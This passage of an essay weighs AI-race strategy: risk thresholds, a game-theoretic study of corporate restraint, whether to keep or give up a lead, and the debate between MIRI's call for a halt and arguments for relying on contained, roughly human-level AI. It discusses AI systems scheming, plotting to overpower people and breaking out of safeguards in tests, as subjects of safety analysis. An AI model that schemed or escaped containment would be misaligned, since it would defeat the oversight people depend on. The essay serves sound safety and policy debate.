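A threshold set in advance protects a company from some of the pressure to carry on when a rival is close behind. Outsiders can also check the company's conduct against it, and rivals can see what would make the company slow down.

But a limit that looks strict can still allow a lot of risk. AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, that outside assessors hold each frontier company to a 1% existential risk per month. Gan calculates that this adds up to about 11% over a year. If five companies ran at that limit and their risks were independent, the total would be about 45% a year. The limit is still far below the risk in Gan's full-speed scenario, which averages nearly 8% a month for a single company.

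The best argument for adjusting the threshold is that whoever sets it doesn't yet know how productive safety research will be, so any fixed rule leaves either the delay or the danger uncertain. A strict limit on risk would delay development only a little if the research goes well, but could delay it by years if the research goes badly. A rule that instead fixes the share of compute that goes to safety, for example at 25%, would keep development on schedule, but the danger would depend on how well the research went.

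*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) advises a project run by the US government to keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems smarter than people, and to keep open the option of abandoning rapid development. Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* similarly has Magma constantly test whether its alignment work is succeeding.

A flexible plan makes it easy to put off a hard decision. For example, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* doesn't specify how many failed attempts should make a developer change its plan, so a company in a hurry can always try again.

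Firm standards are weak in a different way, because a company may drop them. *Ten people on the inside* describes a "safety case" regime that would keep the risk from AI minimal if every developer followed it, but expects competition to make such caution infeasible. Anthropic gave up its old pledge to pause, even though the pledge was less strict than this regime.

A company's firmest commitments should be ones it can keep under pressure. It can decide now when it will review the evidence and what would count as a failed safety method. A limit on total risk probably needs an outside body to enforce it, because the company has too strong a reason to revise its own risk estimate.

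### Act alone or only with rivals and governments

A company can act alone without waiting for a treaty, and doing so may not be against its own interests. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a game between two companies that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the more advanced of their two systems gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

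If the risk is low, the companies race, and joint restraint starting from a tie at the safety line isn't stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable. If the risk is high, restraint can last but constant racing can't. Under restraint, the leader goes a certain distance past the safety line, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The leader pauses alone, for its own profit, while the rival keeps racing.

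Real companies differ from those in the game in ways that mostly make restraint harder. Both companies in the game know how dangerous their systems are, whereas real companies disagree about this. The winner in the game also can't gain permanent control over the loser, so there is less to gain by racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their best systems for a while, because a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem if each company shared its evaluators' findings with the others.

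The main argument for involving governments is that research lasting years would outlast any one company's lead. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* adds that far more money goes into making a race safer than into stopping it, so someone who thinks an international agreement is unlikely might still do more good by working on one. The essay describes the two kinds of work as compatible, but one commenter saw a direct trade-off, because people who aren't trying to stop the race have a reason to speed up the company they consider most careful.

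That trade-off applies when a company decides how fast to go, but it is weaker when the company decides how to divide its staff. A company can pause for a month and use what it learns to argue for a law. The game also suggests that a company's evidence about the risk could matter more than its example. Even purely selfish companies keep racing when the risk is low, and companies that don't believe in the danger won't slow down because of it.

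### Protect the lead or give it up

If safety stays expensive, rivals may refuse to use a careful company's methods, which gives that company reason to protect its lead. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* adds that even a leader could fall behind by spending too much on safety.

The main argument for giving up a lead is that a company could use a large one to seize power. Sharing research would also expose dangerous practices and hidden biases in AI systems, according to Kokotajlo's interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

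Fudenberg and Koh's game shows when giving up a lead might be safe. In the version where companies restrain themselves, a rival that catches up doesn't always overtake. The tied companies both pause if they are only moderately far past the safety line, but both race if they are too far past it. A leader that wants to let its rival catch up should therefore do so before its systems get too far past that line.

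A lead also matters less if a rule requires every developer to use an expensive safety method. Without such a rule, a careful company needs some lead to use the method without falling behind.

### The objection that no lead is long enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, rejects the idea of racing ahead and then using the lead for safety. It holds that the world must not build superintelligence at least until scientists reach a consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. *AI 2040*, according to Axios, instead holds that people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

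The central argument is that developers have to learn about alignment from systems too weak to kill everyone, then rely on those lessons when they build one that could. One defender of MIRI's position compares this to raising a dragon in a city. However much the owners learn while it is small, they can't be sure the lessons will still apply once it can burn the city down. That remains true if the dragon takes ten years to grow instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons with different owners. A longer lead would give a developer more time to study weaker systems, but the developer still couldn't test whether the lessons apply to a system capable of killing everyone before building one.

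MIRI also expects that many problems of aligning superintelligence won't appear in weaker systems. If so, a developer could pass every test on those systems and still learn nothing about the most important problems.

Supporters of a halt also doubt that having many possible routes to success makes success likely. These routes include a breakthrough in interpretability, slightly superhuman AI solving alignment, and AI helping people reason better about what to do. If five independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 41%. But if the same underlying difficulty would defeat all of them, the chance would stay close to 10%.

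### The reply from roughly human-level AI

Researchers at Redwood Research, among others, reply that developers don't have to go straight from today's systems to superintelligence. They may have AI of roughly human ability for some time first. Even if such systems were misaligned, safeguards could contain them, and they could still do useful research. Developers would have to align superintelligence eventually, but they would have much more help by then.

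As AI systems become more capable, they may start plotting against people. The reply depends on whether this would happen before or after they become better than people at almost everything, and so able to win.

If AI becomes very capable well before it starts plotting, it can do excellent research for developers without trying to deceive them. If it starts plotting while still weak, developers can catch it, study why it happens, and test remedies without risking catastrophe. Developers get neither advantage only if AI becomes very capable and starts plotting at about the same time. Defenders of this argument see no strong reason to expect that, and point out that an individual person is clever enough to plot but not to overpower humanity.

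They agree that the last step always carries some risk. But they think the dragon argument shows only that lessons from weak systems might not carry over to stronger ones, whereas MIRI needs to show that they probably won't. By comparison, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody tested it there.

One defender guesses there is a 60% chance that AI systems won't scheme until somewhat after they surpass top experts at almost everything. The same person sees about a 35% chance that this holds and that people also have enough time to hand alignment work to the systems successfully. Even this fairly hopeful estimate makes the main route more likely to fail than succeed, though other routes would add to the chance of a good outcome.

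The reply also depends on having more time than a company's lead usually provides. Its defenders discuss a period of two or three years with roughly human-level AI. Gradual progress across all companies could produce such a period without any company being three years ahead. But if AI research accelerated sharply, the period could shrink to months, and the leader could extend it by no more than the length of its lead.

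### What each side would have to show

MIRI's supporters would have to show that safety methods usually stop working as systems become more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a small piece of evidence for this, since it behaved worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. The case would be stronger if the same pattern appeared across many methods and developers, especially if tests on weaker systems had given no reason to expect the failures.

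Supporters of a halt would also have to show that it could last. Hidden projects, better algorithms and changes of government would all threaten it. The halt would end only when scientists agreed that building superintelligence was safe, so its supporters need to explain how scientists could reach that agreement without studying more capable systems.

Anyone who plans to use human-level AI for alignment research has to show that it can do the hardest parts of the research, not just solve well-defined problems. A better test would be to give AI systems open questions in alignment whose answers people could confirm later, and check whether independent experts accept the results. The systems would also have to produce good work under the restrictions used to contain them.

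The evidence that the safeguards work needs to be stronger. OpenAI fixed the flaws that its September break-out tests exposed, but the safeguards would have to withstand repeated attacks by much more capable systems before anyone could rely on them for months.

Finally, defenders of the reply would have to show that AIs would start plotting long enough before they were able to win. Researchers could look for early scheming in weaker models, develop a remedy, and test whether it still works in models several steps more capable. If they found no scheming, they would also need evidence that their methods could detect it. The final step to superintelligence would remain untested, so even with a long record of success, a government couldn't know how much risk to accept at that step, or how that risk compares with the risk that a halt collapses.
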